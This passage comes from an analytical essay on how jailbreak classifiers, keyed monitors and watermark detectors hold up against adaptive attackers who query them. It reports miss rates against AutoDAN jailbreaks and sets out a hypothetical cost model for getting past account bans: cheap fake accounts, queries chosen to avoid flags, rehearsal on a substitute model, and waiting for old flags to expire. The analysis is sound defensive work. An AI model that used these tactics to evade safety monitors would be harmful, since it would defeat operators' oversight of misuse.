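In tests by Aremu and colleagues, the attacker knew the method, had the original model and could query the protected one without limit, but didn't have the key and never saw the monitor's verdict. Three of the four families of jailbreak they used came from fixed collections, such as role-play and translation. The fourth, AutoDAN, improves its prompts by automatic search. In an adaptive version of AutoDAN, the attacker also built a monitor with a different key and kept only prompts that got past it.

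The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed when it flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | AutoDAN practised on a substitute monitor |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a downloadable classifier | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, a downloadable classifier | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, in which the key cuts the miss rate from 79% to 37%. But practising against the wrong key made the attack less effective, so a sensible attacker would use the ordinary version. If the attacker picks the better attack for each monitor, the miss rates are 88 to 93% without a key and 68% with one. The key still helps, but by less than in the last column.

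Practising on several keys at once didn't help much either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 got past four substitute monitors, and 6 of those also got past a fifth. That is about the same rate as with one substitute, though 16 prompts are too few to be sure.

Like an ordinary probe, the monitor adds little computation. However, it requires changing the model, which lowered scores on seven standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. The monitor can also give the defender more detail without giving users more feedback. With a separate direction for each of 20 planted secrets, it correctly identified the secret disclosed in an answer 80% of the time.

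Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor. This matters if the operator acts on the monitor's alarms, because an attacker whose account is closed learns that something was flagged. Waiting a few days and closing accounts in groups would make that information less precise, but it would also leave a dangerous user active for longer.

### What would 33,000 accounts cost?

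If a defender bans accounts for flagged queries, an attacker uses up accounts by sending them. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifier, which took 660,000 queries and cost $330, using accounts that were exempt from bans. They recommend monitoring queries in batches as well as one at a time, because the attack sets off so many flags.

Here is a purely hypothetical sum for the same attack without the exemption. Suppose the classifier flags half the queries, the operator closes an account after ten flags, and a new account costs $5. The attack sets off 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, which cost $165,000, or 500 times as much as the queries. In general, the total is

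N × (c + f × a / b),

where N is the number of queries, c the price of each, f the share flagged, a the price of an account and b the number of flags that closes it.

Five dollars may be far too high an estimate for the price of a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account through a text-message check. The average over a year was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. At the American price, 33,000 accounts would cost $8,580. An AI company may also ask for a payment card or an identity document, which would cost the attacker more. Some purchased checks also fail. In attempts to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

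The attacker can also avoid flags. A search at the boundary gets about half its queries flagged, which makes each answer as informative as possible. If the attacker chooses safer queries, so that only 5% are flagged, each answer carries at most 0.29 bits instead of 1. Collecting the same amount of information then takes about 2.3 million queries but raises only about 115,000 flags. This is the best case for the attacker, because it assumes the search uses information just as efficiently when each answer carries less of it.

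An attacker can save more queries by rehearsing on a substitute model. If 90% of the search happens there, the operator sees only 66,000 queries. The actual saving depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and the attacker still has to pay to run the substitute.

| Hypothetical case | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 33,000 | $165,000 | $330 |
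| Accounts cost $0.26 | 33,000 | $8,580 | $330 |
| Only 5% of queries flagged | 11,500 | $57,600 | $1,150 |
| 90% of the search done on a substitute | 3,300 | $16,500 | $33 |
| All three changes | 1,150 | $300 | $115 |

With all three changes, the attack costs about $415, not much more than it did without bans. The $165,000 estimate therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open an account and how useful a substitute is, neither of which depends on the classifier's accuracy.

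Organised attackers can also get thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. One reselling service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those Anthropic banned. Under the rule of ten flags, 20,000 accounts would last about 400,000 of the 660,000 queries, so the service would need replacements to finish the attack.

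That reseller mixed the companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Mixing would defeat a rule based on the share of an account's requests that the classifier flags. A rule that counts flags would still work, but closing the account would also cut off the unrelated customers. Closing a stolen account likewise harms its owner, while the thief moves on to another. However, shared payment methods and synchronised timing helped Anthropic to connect accounts. If a single discovery closes hundreds of accounts, the attacker needs many more than 33,000.

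Waiting helps the attacker only if old flags expire. A business that sends 20,000 innocent requests would collect ten false flags at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so the operator has a good reason to let old flags expire. If they expire after a month, an account can collect nine flags a month indefinitely, which allows 18 queries a month if half are flagged. With 1,000 accounts, the attack would need no replacement accounts but would take about three years, and the operator would probably have retrained the classifier by then.

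### When the public needs the answer

Bans and silent monitors suit misuse classifiers because honest users rarely need to know how a classifier judged a particular sentence. People use a watermark detector, however, specifically to get its answer. If the company that made a picture lets anyone check it for a watermark, the person removing the mark can check it too. The company could keep the detector to itself, but then everyone else would have to take its word on whether the picture is marked.

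Cryptography resolves only part of this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the secret key. This protects readers against a dishonest company, but Choi and colleagues point out that the attacker still learns whether the mark is there, which is enough to search for the boundary.

Query limits also work poorly for public checking. Three queries per file may be enough for a student's program, which one teacher will check. But when a photograph spreads online, thousands of people may submit screenshots, crops and compressed copies of it, which look much like an attacker's small variations. If all these copies shared a limit of three queries, honest people would get no answer after the third.

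The service could return the stored result for any close copy, as AdvQDet does. This would often be right, because the copies come from the same original, and it would make small changes useless to an attacker. But someone could submit a cleaned copy first, and every marked copy after it would come back as "absent". A forger could also submit a marked picture first and then circulate an altered one, which would come back as "present".

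Restricting the detector to selected organisations, such as newsrooms and research groups, keeps the number of queries low and makes a ban a more serious penalty, because a newsroom can't easily replace its account. Ordinary readers then depend on those organisations to do the checking for them.

A company could also put two watermarks with separate keys in each picture, publish a detector for one and give only investigators the detector for the other. An attacker who removed the public mark wouldn't know whether the private one had survived. But some edits would destroy both marks, and each mark would have to be fainter than a single one to keep the picture looking the same.
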